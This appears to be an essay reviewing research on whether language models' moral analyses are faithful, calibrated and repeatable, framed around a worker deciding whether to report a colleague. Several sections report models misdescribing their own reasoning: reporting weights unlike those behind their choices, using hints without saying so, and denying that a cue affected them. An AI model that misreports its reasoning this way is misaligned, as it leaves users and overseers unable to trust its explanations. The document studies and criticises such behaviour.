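Every fact moves the verdict in the direction that the table implies, but the sizes of the effects don't match the stated weights. The job has the largest weight and the smallest effect. Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation here is 0.69 if the cons count as negative numbers, but −0.46 if we ignore the signs and compare only the sizes. A decent correlation may therefore mean only that the model correctly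 separates pros from cons.

Honesty isn't in the table because it is relevant to every version of the case, so adding or removing facts can't reveal its effective weight.

### Reporting weights that came from training

Even if a model's stated weights closely match what drives its verdict, the model could have guessed them, since almost anyone would expect a person's job to matter. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

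1. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos. The options differ on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.
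3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices with logistic regression. These estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

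The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. As a control, the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned the random preferences, the same questions. Their answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The trained models also couldn't have worked out their weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations.

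These weights have signs, however, so the problem with Ana's correlation applies here too. If weights were spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that reported every direction correctly but always gave the same size would get a correlation of about 0.87. If it reported 81% of the directions correctly, with mistakes unrelated to size, the correlation would be 0.54. A model could therefore produce this result by reporting most of the directions correctly, even if its reported sizes were uninformative. But 50 choices give only a rough estimate of a character's weights, and errors in that estimate would lower the correlation even if the reports were perfect.

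Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the researchers hadn't trained into the models. For these characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

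The example of Jean Valjean's cereal is closer to Ana's case than the example of Macbeth's condo is, because the model already had the preferences. But common sense may explain part of the match between the model's report and its choices, since the same assumptions about Valjean could guide both. A report based on common sense would still be useful when the model chooses as most people would expect, but it would be least useful for detecting a quirk that common sense wouldn't predict, such as the pull towards "no".

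### Following weights without being able to report them

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They measured two correlations separately. Decision performance is the correlation between the random weights and the weights behind the model's choices. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights behind the choices and the weights the model reports.

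After 1,000 training steps, the largest model scored 0.82 on decision performance but only 0.25 on faithfulness. After 3,000 steps it scored 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. So for a long stretch of training, the model chose according to one set of weights and described another. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also learned to choose well, but their faithfulness ended up negative, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

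The delay may be specific to Qwen3. In Google's Gemma 4 models, faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low, and only the 31-billion-parameter version combined good choices with faithful reports. Thinking before answering may also keep reports faithful. With reasoning mode on, the large Qwen model's faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, though this result comes from a single training run.

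A report can also be accurate without coming from the process that produced the choice, just as someone might correctly guess why they bought a car. To look for a shared process, Atkinson and colleagues took 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in faithfulness, and measured which of the parameters added in training mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some unfaithful models scored as high as some faithful ones, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. It also requires access to a model's internals, which Ana doesn't have for ChatGPT.

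These experiments show that a model can report its weights with some accuracy, but that making good choices doesn't guarantee an accurate report. It is less clear how much of this applies to moral weights. The researchers trained the models to add up five weighted attributes, so there was a definite set of weights to report. If moral factors interact in a model's choices, as Kagan's objection suggests they should, there may be no single correct weight for each factor.

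Companies also train chat models to talk about morality in particular ways, but they have little reason to do the same for condos. That training could make a model's reports about its moral weights more accurate, or it could teach the model to give admirable answers regardless of what drives its choices. In a structured moral analysis, the table and the verdict usually appear in the same reply, so whichever comes first can influence the other.

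### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested the effect of the order in which models reason and decide. They gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine and had them either reason before deciding or decide and then explain. An LLM judge sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. Half of the types concerned consequences, such as saving the most lives, and half concerned duties or rights, such as treating all lives as equal.

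| Order | Reasons about consequences | Reasons about duties or rights | Score for saving the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then decide | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.79 |
| Decide, then explain | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.64 |

Samway and colleagues' averages suggest that duties come up more often in reasoning before a decision than in reasoning after it. They say that reasoning before a decision tends to favour duties, but their averages for it are almost evenly split and lean slightly towards consequences.

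This shift may reflect a change in the decisions themselves, although it looks like rationalisation. Models that decided first saved the larger group less often, so they had different choices to explain. For example, a model that saved one doctor instead of five criminals may well cite the doctor's future contribution, which counts as a consequence.

Across models, the reasons given before a decision were much better than those given afterwards at predicting how often a model saved the larger group. This compares models with one another, so it doesn't prove that the reasons drove any particular choice, but it adds to the case for asking for the factors before the verdict.

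The reasons a model gives also depend on what the user asks. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined dilemmas like Ana's, about whether to report someone. When asked what would be morally right, models often favoured reporting and appealed to fairness, but they cited a different mix of values when asked what a person would actually do in the same dilemma. The values they cited for their own decisions closely matched those they cited for what was right. If Ana asks what most people in her position would do, the factors listed may differ from those behind the model's advice.

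### Do the reasons fit the choice?

A model could give its reasons first and still make a choice that doesn't follow from them. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this mismatch in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas. One was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. LLM judges placed each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

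The judges put 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, where only about 20% of people's answers fall. Each model's profile was nearly identical across the dilemmas, with a consistency score above 0.90 out of 1, and the average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a stolen food case to 5.61 for a trolley problem. Two answers can both appeal to universal principles while one cites honesty and the other the right to life, so Kasat and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models produce "logically indistinguishable" responses to different problems. But if almost every answer sounds principled, Ana can't take a principled tone as a sign that the model has looked closely at her case.

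The stage of the reasoning was strongly associated with the chosen action, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, more often combined high-stage arguments with choices that Kasat and colleagues classed as lower-stage. They call this "moral decoupling" and describe it as a logical inconsistency.

The problem with that measure is that Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for an action, not the action itself. In the Heinz dilemma, someone can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it at any stage, so a "lower-stage choice" need not contradict a higher-stage argument for it. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may reward the same style of moral language that the models learned in training, and that people still need to check the scores. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a table's weights match its verdict.

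### General claims about values

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it cares about. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate their agreement with 15 statements about their own altruism. The models then chose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 situations, such as keeping $100 or donating it all. Their average rating was 77.5% of the way up the scale, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

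The two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Andric also framed the choices as advice to a friend, and a generous adviser might reasonably hesitate to tell a friend to give away all the money. A more useful test is whether the models that rated themselves as more altruistic also chose more altruistically. That correlation was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so 24 models were too few to tell whether there is no link or a fairly strong one.

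Individual models varied widely. Grok 4 Fast had a self-rating of 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a self-rating of 81% and did so 85% of the time.

General principles are also too vague to settle cases, which can make a consistent model look inconsistent. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a GPT model agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. The paper counts the last answer as a deviation from the model's stated principle. But all three answers are consistent if killing someone counts as between 2.5 and 5 times as bad as letting someone die. Varying the numbers came close to measuring that weight, which the general question was too coarse to reveal.

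### Influences that never reach the list

A table can also leave out something that affected the verdict. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups to save, or which of two people fitted a description. They then added a cue favouring one option, such as a sentence saying the user would be happy if the model chose it. Sometimes the model chose that option significantly less often with the cue than without it.

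In a sample of trials, the researchers then asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it, and whether the attempt had worked. In 78% of the trials where a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. The denials came mainly from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 rarely showed the effect, but when it did in the group-saving task, it admitted this 92% of the time.

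Some of these denials were true. If a cue raises the number of choices for the other option from 50 in 100 to 65 in 100, as few as 15 of those 65 choices may have depended on the cue, and a denial would be true of the other 50. But the model has no way to distinguish the two kinds of case, so an answer that the cue may have had an effect would be more accurate.

Longer reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Kasat and colleagues point to *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints about the answer into questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often used the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Both models are now old, but GPT-5.2's denials show that a newer model has the same problem.

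Ana might mention in passing that her manager would be delighted if someone reported the colleague. The remark could change the model's advice even if the table has no row for it. The manager's wishes would then have a stated weight of zero, and Ana could discover their effective weight only by deleting the remark and asking again.

### Acceptable answers and moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, while competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is important for predicting how a model will behave, because a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason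 may go wrong in cases where that reason no longer leads to the right answer.

Language models can reach the same verdicts as people while attributing different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), most models, like people, judged whistleblowers more favourably than those who stayed silent about wrongdoing. But the models rated altruistic motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and competitive motives 1.07 points lower. A model with this tendency might give Ana the same advice as a sensible friend without ever mentioning that she may want her colleague's job. These ratings are only what the models wrote about motives, so they don't establish what produced the judgements.

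Haas and colleagues recommend testing moral competence by changing both relevant and irrelevant details. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, gave UAB Reporter (2026) the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. A competent model's verdict should depend on the party but not on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. The cases also need to be new, since a model may have learned the answers to familiar ones. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

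This test uses effective weights but doesn't measure whether the model can report them. A model could respond to all the right considerations but describe their importance inaccurately. It would still give Ana better advice than a model that consistently sides with whoever tells the story and correctly reports doing so, even though the second model's table would be more accurate.

### Does it matter where an argument came from?

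Many readers will feel that it doesn't matter whether the stated weights drove the verdict. If honesty counts in favour of reporting, it counts whether or not it influenced the model. We judge a lawyer's argument by its premises and logic, without needing to know whether the lawyer believes it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, similarly argue for assessing the quality of a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdicts. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* maintains that current models give more sophisticated and sensible answers to moral questions than most people would.

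This reply works well when a person does the weighing. Ana can treat the table as suggestions, check the facts, decide for herself how much each one matters and ignore the verdict. Suppose she had overlooked that a junior employee is under suspicion and finds it in the table. That fact matters just as much even if the model added it to justify a decision it had already made.

Even then, a list written to support a conclusion may leave out some points, and Ana can't judge points she doesn't see. A lawyer's argument is selective too, but in court another lawyer argues the other side.

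The reply fails when someone leaves the verdict to the model. Suppose a company has a model decide which of several hundred misconduct complaints to investigate. A manager reads 20 of the tables and finds every argument sound. If the model writes its tables to fit its decisions, it could be choosing the complaints with the best grammar, and the sound arguments in those 20 tables would not help the manager predict the next hundred decisions. The company would learn more by submitting polished and clumsy versions of the same complaint and comparing the outcomes.

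Calculating the verdict with the net score formula solves only part of the problem, because a model that already favours one answer can choose numbers that lead to it. In Ana's table, raising the job's magnitude from 6 to 9 and its confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the net score from +3.5 to −1.6, and neither new number would look unreasonable to a reader. To detect this, the company would need to check whether the job's numbers change between two complaints that differ only in a detail unrelated to the job.

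## Are the confidence levels too high?

Few readers would object to a confidence level of 0.9 beside the colleague's job, partly because the column heading doesn't specify which of at least four possible claims the number refers to.

| Confidence that … | Example from the job line of Ana's table | Proper effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| a fact holds | The employer will dismiss him if she reports him | Multiply the magnitude by it |
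| the fact is morally relevant | His dismissal counts against reporting, even if he is guilty | Multiply by it, if moral doubts work like factual ones |
| the magnitude is right | The dismissal deserves a 6, not a 3 or a 9 | Use the average of the plausible magnitudes |
| the verdict is right | Ana should report him | None, because it isn't about this line |

The net score always multiplies the magnitude by the confidence level. This works when the doubt is about whether a harm will happen, since a 50% chance of a harm worth 6 has an expected weight of 3. It's a mistake when the doubt is about how much the harm should weigh. If losing the job could deserve a weight anywhere from 3 to 9, the average is still about 6, and halving it because the exact figure is uncertain would give the lowest value in the range.

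Several doubts can also apply to one line. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the employer dismisses him and an 80% chance that a guilty man's dismissal counts against reporting him. Multiplying these gives 0.4, which is what the job line should get. If the model enters 0.5, Ana can't tell whether it left out the moral doubt or used a slightly higher chance of dismissal.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of a small Meta model, contains real examples of this confusion. In one reply to a trolley problem, the model wrote that there was no one "right" answer, offered a common argument for diverting the trolley, and gave its confidence as 8. In another, it wrote that the decision depended on individual moral perspectives and again gave an 8. These scores may express confidence that utilitarians would divert the trolley, or that the question has no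 single answer, neither of which is confidence in a verdict.

### Comparing confidence with results

In a test of calibration, a model that marks 100 claims 0.9 and gets 75 of them right has a gap of 0.15 and is overconfident. Researchers usually combine such gaps into the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of claims:

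$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of claims in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of claims, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of the bin's claims that hold, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated confidence. If the same model marks another 100 claims 0.6 and 70 of them hold, that bin's gap is 0.10 and the ECE is 0.125. Average confidence exceeds average accuracy by only 0.025, because confidence is too high in one bin and too low in the other, so the gaps partly cancel.

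Ana can't run this test on her own table, because even a perfectly calibrated model would often be right on only eight of ten claims marked 0.9. She would need many tables, and she could score only their factual entries, since no later event will show whether loyalty to a thief has any moral weight.

Some of the factual entries are also hard to score. "Retaliation" is a forecast of what the colleague will do if Ana reports him, so if she doesn't report him, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. A researcher who collected hundreds of such tables could score only the forecasts about the options people chose. If people tend to follow the model's verdicts, most of those forecasts will be ones where the predicted harms were small.

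### Confidence on questions with right answers

Most calibration research uses trivia, exams and forecasts, which have right answers. Moral questions may not have right answers, so the results apply directly only to the factual entries in a table of pros and cons.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on general knowledge, science, reading comprehension, law-school logic puzzles and spotting false answers. On average, the models were 88% confident in their preferred answers and got 79% right.

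The size of the gap depends on the difficulty of the questions, so Ana can't correct a table by subtracting 9 points. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on the science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, because if confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones.

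Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%.

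| LifeEval results | Average confidence | Average true probability | ECE | Correlation between confidence and true probability | Confidence given as a multiple of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 | 61.1% |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 | 91.4% |

The reasoning models did very well here. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence barely changed as the task got harder, so its overconfidence rose almost one-for-one with difficulty.

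It's unclear how much of the reasoning models' advantage came from reasoning, since several of the chat models were also older or smaller. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Both results could be right, because a reasoning model may report its confidence better than a chat model and still become more overconfident when it reasons for longer. Asking a model to reason for longer about Ana's case therefore won't necessarily improve the confidence column.

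*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models with published data on people, using physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. When GPT-4o gave its answer and confidence together, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 2.9 percentage points on high-school biology, where it got 94.8% right, and 48.5 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35.0% right.

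Asking for confidence and answers separately helped. Xu, Wen and colleagues showed the models ten questions and asked how many they could answer correctly, then had them answer the questions separately. GPT-4o's ECE on expert chemistry fell to 16.1 points. Its average across the nine combinations of subject and level fell from 23.2 to 13.2, a drop of 43%. The paper's text gives the drop as 58.4%, but that figure matches Claude 3 Sonnet's results, which suggests that two columns of averages were swapped. The method also overcorrected on some easy subjects. Llama 3's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its estimates were now too low.

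They also found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A user who begins with "you are a distinguished ethicist" may therefore get higher confidence levels without a better analysis.

A model's confidence also depends on who wrote the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Calibration improved by up to 26% when the researchers presented a model's answer as the user's. In a structured moral analysis, the model usually rates factors it has just written itself, which is the condition that produced higher confidence in the study.

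Some studies report much larger errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, accuracy must have been 40% or lower, so the models mostly failed these tasks. The result fits the hard-easy effect and doesn't contradict the 9-point average.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a different problem. Six of the seven models it tested gave a confidence of 95% or more on over 87% of questions, and two never gave a low figure in more than 500 trials. The paper calls this a failure of validity, not of calibration, because readers can't use a number that hardly ever changes to tell a sound answer from a shaky one. It tested only small models under one set of conditions, and the LifeEval results show that larger reasoning models can do much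 better.

### What uniform confidence does to the verdict

If the model gives every factor in Ana's table a confidence of 0.9, the net score falls from +3.5 to +0.9. "Stops the loss" stays at 3.6 because its confidence was already 0.9, but the job rises from 3.0 to 5.4 and retaliation from 0.8 to 1.8. Giving every factor the same high confidence makes the two most doubtful forecasts count almost as much as if they were certain.

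Overconfidence can change a verdict only if the model exaggerates its confidence in some factors more than in others. Ana's magnitudes add up to 12 for reporting and 11 against, so any uniform confidence level $c$ gives a net score of $c \times (12 - 11)$. Marking everything 0.6 gives +0.6, which still favors reporting. Likewise, halving all the original levels would halve the net score and leave the verdict unchanged.

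Partial flattening is more realistic. If the model moves each confidence level halfway towards 1, so that 0.4 becomes 0.7 and 0.9 becomes 0.95, the net score is about +2.3. The verdict is the same in both versions, but it depends much more on the magnitudes. With the original confidence levels, raising the magnitude of retaliation from 2 to 4 still gives a net score of +2.7. With every factor at 0.9, the same change gives −0.9, and the model advises Ana to keep quiet.

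Overconfidence inflates the weight of far-fetched factors most. A model might add that the scandal could bankrupt the firm, with a magnitude of 10. If the chance is 2%, this factor should lower the original net score by 0.2. With a confidence level of 0.9, it lowers the score by 9.0, which is enough to decide the case. Asking for 20 considerations can lead a model to include such factors, so the longer the list, the more it matters whether the confidence levels separate likely harms from remote ones.

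### When there is no answer key

For the moral entries, researchers need a substitute for the right answer, such as agreement among experts. If seven in ten philosophers think that loyalty to a thief counts for something, a model that enters 0.7 has correctly predicted their opinion, but that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that loyalty counts, since most philosophers could be wrong. Expert disagreement is more useful as a sign of overconfidence. A 0.95 is probably too high on a question that still divides people who have studied it for years. But experts are expensive, and even the MoReBench philosophers often disagreed about whether an answer had met a criterion, which should be easier to settle than how much loyalty matters.

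Ordinary people's agreement is easier to measure. A researcher can ask a model what percentage of people would find an act acceptable and compare its prediction with the actual percentage. This question has a right answer, though only about opinion. Russo and colleagues made a similar comparison with their 1,618 dilemmas, but calculated the model's percentage from its repeated verdicts. On average, the best GPT models were 25 percentage points from the human figure and the Claude models 28. Combining verdicts from different models reduced the gap to 22 points, but having models answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help. These gaps don't show how well a model would predict the human split if asked directly, because it could give the same verdict every time and still correctly predict that people are divided.

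The third substitute is spread, meaning how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts with more spread were more likely to flip when the researchers altered the case. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so spread helps predict which verdicts are fragile, but only weakly for GPT-4.1. Spread also can't reveal a consistent mistake, such as always siding with the narrator, because the model's verdicts wouldn't vary.

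Researchers disagree about whether it is a good sign when a model's choices vary between runs in close cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* treats this variation as a fault, because nobody can predict a coin-flip choice or explain it on moral grounds. Its decisiveness score averages $1 - 4p(1-p)$ over increasingly serious versions of a case, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. An even split scores 0, an 80–20 split scores 0.36, and a model that always makes the same choice scores 1. A model that chose each option half the time because the case was perfectly balanced would therefore get the lowest possible score.

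The complaint is fair, though, for someone in Ana's position. If the model recommends reporting in half of its runs, she sees one firm recommendation and can't tell that another run might have differed. A model that answered "this is very close" every time would be just as uncertain but more useful to her. Variation between runs helps only people who ask repeatedly, so an accurate confidence level in each reply would be useful.

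Confidence levels can also be inconsistent with each other, which can be shown without knowing the right answer. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models on opposite sides of a debate for their chances of winning. In 61.7% of 240 debates, both sides' final estimates were above 50%, and in 32.5% both were above 75%. Two debaters can reasonably disagree about their chances in a single debate, but only one can win, so a pattern this common means that many of the estimates were too high. When the researchers reminded models debating copies of themselves that the chance of winning was 50%, the two estimates never both rose above 75%. The reminder may have given the models the answer without making them better at judging arguments.

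The same test works for verdicts. If a model is 80% sure that Ana should report her colleague and, in another conversation, 70% sure that she should keep quiet, the two figures can't both be right.

### Firm answers to close questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) examined how certain 28 early models were when choosing between two actions. The survey had 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The researchers asked each question in six forms, varying the format and the order of the options, and sampled several answers to each form. Shi and Scherrer (2024) explain in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* that certainty here means how reliably a model picks an action, not how confident it sounds.

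Most of the models chose the common-sense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Seven, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Claude models, were less uncertain in the ambiguous cases. Their entropy there averaged 0.7, on a scale where 0 means a model always makes the same choice and 1 means it splits evenly between two. Scherrer and colleagues describe this as roughly an 80–20 split. The average alone doesn't establish that, because a model that split evenly in 70% of the cases and always made the same choice in each of the rest would also average 0.7.

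GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree with one another. In one case close to Ana's, a friend at work wins a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work and refuses to admit it to the boss. All four models strongly preferred telling the colleague over keeping quiet. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the models tend to agree because they were trained on human preferences.

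Whether the models were overconfident depends on how close the cases were. The researchers made the cases ambiguous by pairing two unattractive actions. They did not choose cases on which people split evenly, and many people would probably tell the colleague too. The models tested are also long out of date.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared language models, including newer ones, with people. It measured how much of each respondent group's judgement fell near an even split. The figure was 0.6 for people but 0.2 or less for the Claude 4.5 and GPT models, which the paper classes as overconfident. GPT-4o mini was among them, even though it agreed with people's preferred answers most often, at 0.65. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and weaker model, came closest to people's level of hesitation, at 0.5. The paper warns that some other models' indecision looks more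 like randomness than a response to ambiguity.

The objection to the Moral Machine comparison applies here too, since a single model needn't be as divided as a crowd. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) partly answers it. The researchers gave nine models choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models with people in earlier experiments. In choices that varied age, drinking habits and number of dependents, people went against the majority 17.31% of the time. For eight of the models, the reported figure was between 0.24% and 6.19%. Those figures are open to the same objection, but the researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. Any individual can choose to flip a coin, so disagreement within a crowd doesn't explain that choice. People chose it regularly across the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku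 chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train four open models to hesitate, using 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none of these models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the human participant had made a definite choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the participant had flipped.

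The task may be partly to blame for that failure, since one person's toss-up decisions are hard to predict from three facts about two patients. The best of the trained models correctly predicted 65.8% of the decisions, about the same as simpler programs built only for this dataset. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to express doubt more often without learning when to express it. Similarly, an instruction to "be less confident" could lower every confidence level in Ana's table without separating the doubtful factors from the sure ones.

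The models in these studies made moral choices but weren't asked to rate individual factors. A model that rarely treats a choice as close may well assign high confidence levels to its reasons too, though it could choose firmly and still assign modest ones.

### How people respond to confident wording

Overconfidence does more harm if readers believe it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two Llama models to express certainty or doubt in their answers to exam questions. Human annotators then rated how strong GPT-4o's wording was. Expressions such as "I am 100% sure" counted as strong. Across five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. In English, 11% were wrong, compared with about 19% of all its English answers, so strongly worded answers were more reliable than average, but not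 nearly as reliable as the wording implied. For the smaller Llama model, 49% of strongly worded answers were wrong.

In a separate experiment, bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions and the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's …". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on about 65% of the strongly worded replies. Rathi and colleagues multiplied that rate by the error rate for each language and estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time when GPT-4o used strong wording. This assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as a right one, which is reasonable here because participants never saw the answers.

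The error rates came from exam questions in many subjects and the reliance rates from geography trivia, so the estimate may not hold for moral advice. Ana can't look up whether honesty outweighs a man's livelihood, which may make her more dependent on the model. But she has moral views of her own, so a confident tone may impress her less than it would on a geography question.

Removing the confident phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because earlier research that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. A line such as "he may lose his job: 6" becomes a plain statement once someone drops the confidence column to make the table easier to read. A cautious phrase that makes an English reader check the answer may also not have the same effect in translation, since participants were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese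 than in English.

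## Does the analysis hold when the question is repeated or reworded?

Suppose Ana asks about her colleague again in a new conversation. She might paste in the same message, reword it, or mention that her train was late. None of this changes what he did or what she should do about it, so the second table should match the first.

The tables can differ in their magnitudes, in which factors they include, and in their verdicts. Small random changes in the magnitudes affect the verdict least. If each of the six magnitudes in Ana's table goes up or down by one point at random, there are 64 possible outcomes, and the net score falls below zero (to −0.4) only in the one where every change counts against reporting. Leaving out a factor can have a larger effect. Without the honesty line, the net score is −0.5, so the verdict changes even though every other number is the same.

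### The same prompt again

A chat model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured how often this changes a verdict. The researchers asked four models to judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model judged each post three times, choosing among five verdicts such as "narrator at fault" and "nobody at fault". GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%.

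A table of factors has many more parts that can vary than a single verdict. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues came a little closer to testing such a table in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026). They gave six chat models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90 short descriptions of bad behaviour. The behaviour in each violated one moral concern, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others. The models rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers ran the whole set five times within five hours, in a different order each time.

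They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the acts and not from differences between runs. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. They also report a second measure, Cronbach's alpha, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The second set of figures looks much better because it describes the average of all five runs. If one run has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ runs has reliability

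$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Gemini's 0.51 becomes 0.84 when $k$ is 5. Someone who asks only once gets the 0.51.

Loyalty was one of the least repeatable concerns. The correlation was 0.05 for Gemini and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the other models, compared with 0.60 to 0.90 for sanctity (disgusting or degrading acts). The models rated most disloyal acts as only mildly wrong, and when ratings are close together, a one-point change is enough to change their order. The low correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that the loyalty ratings changed more than the others.

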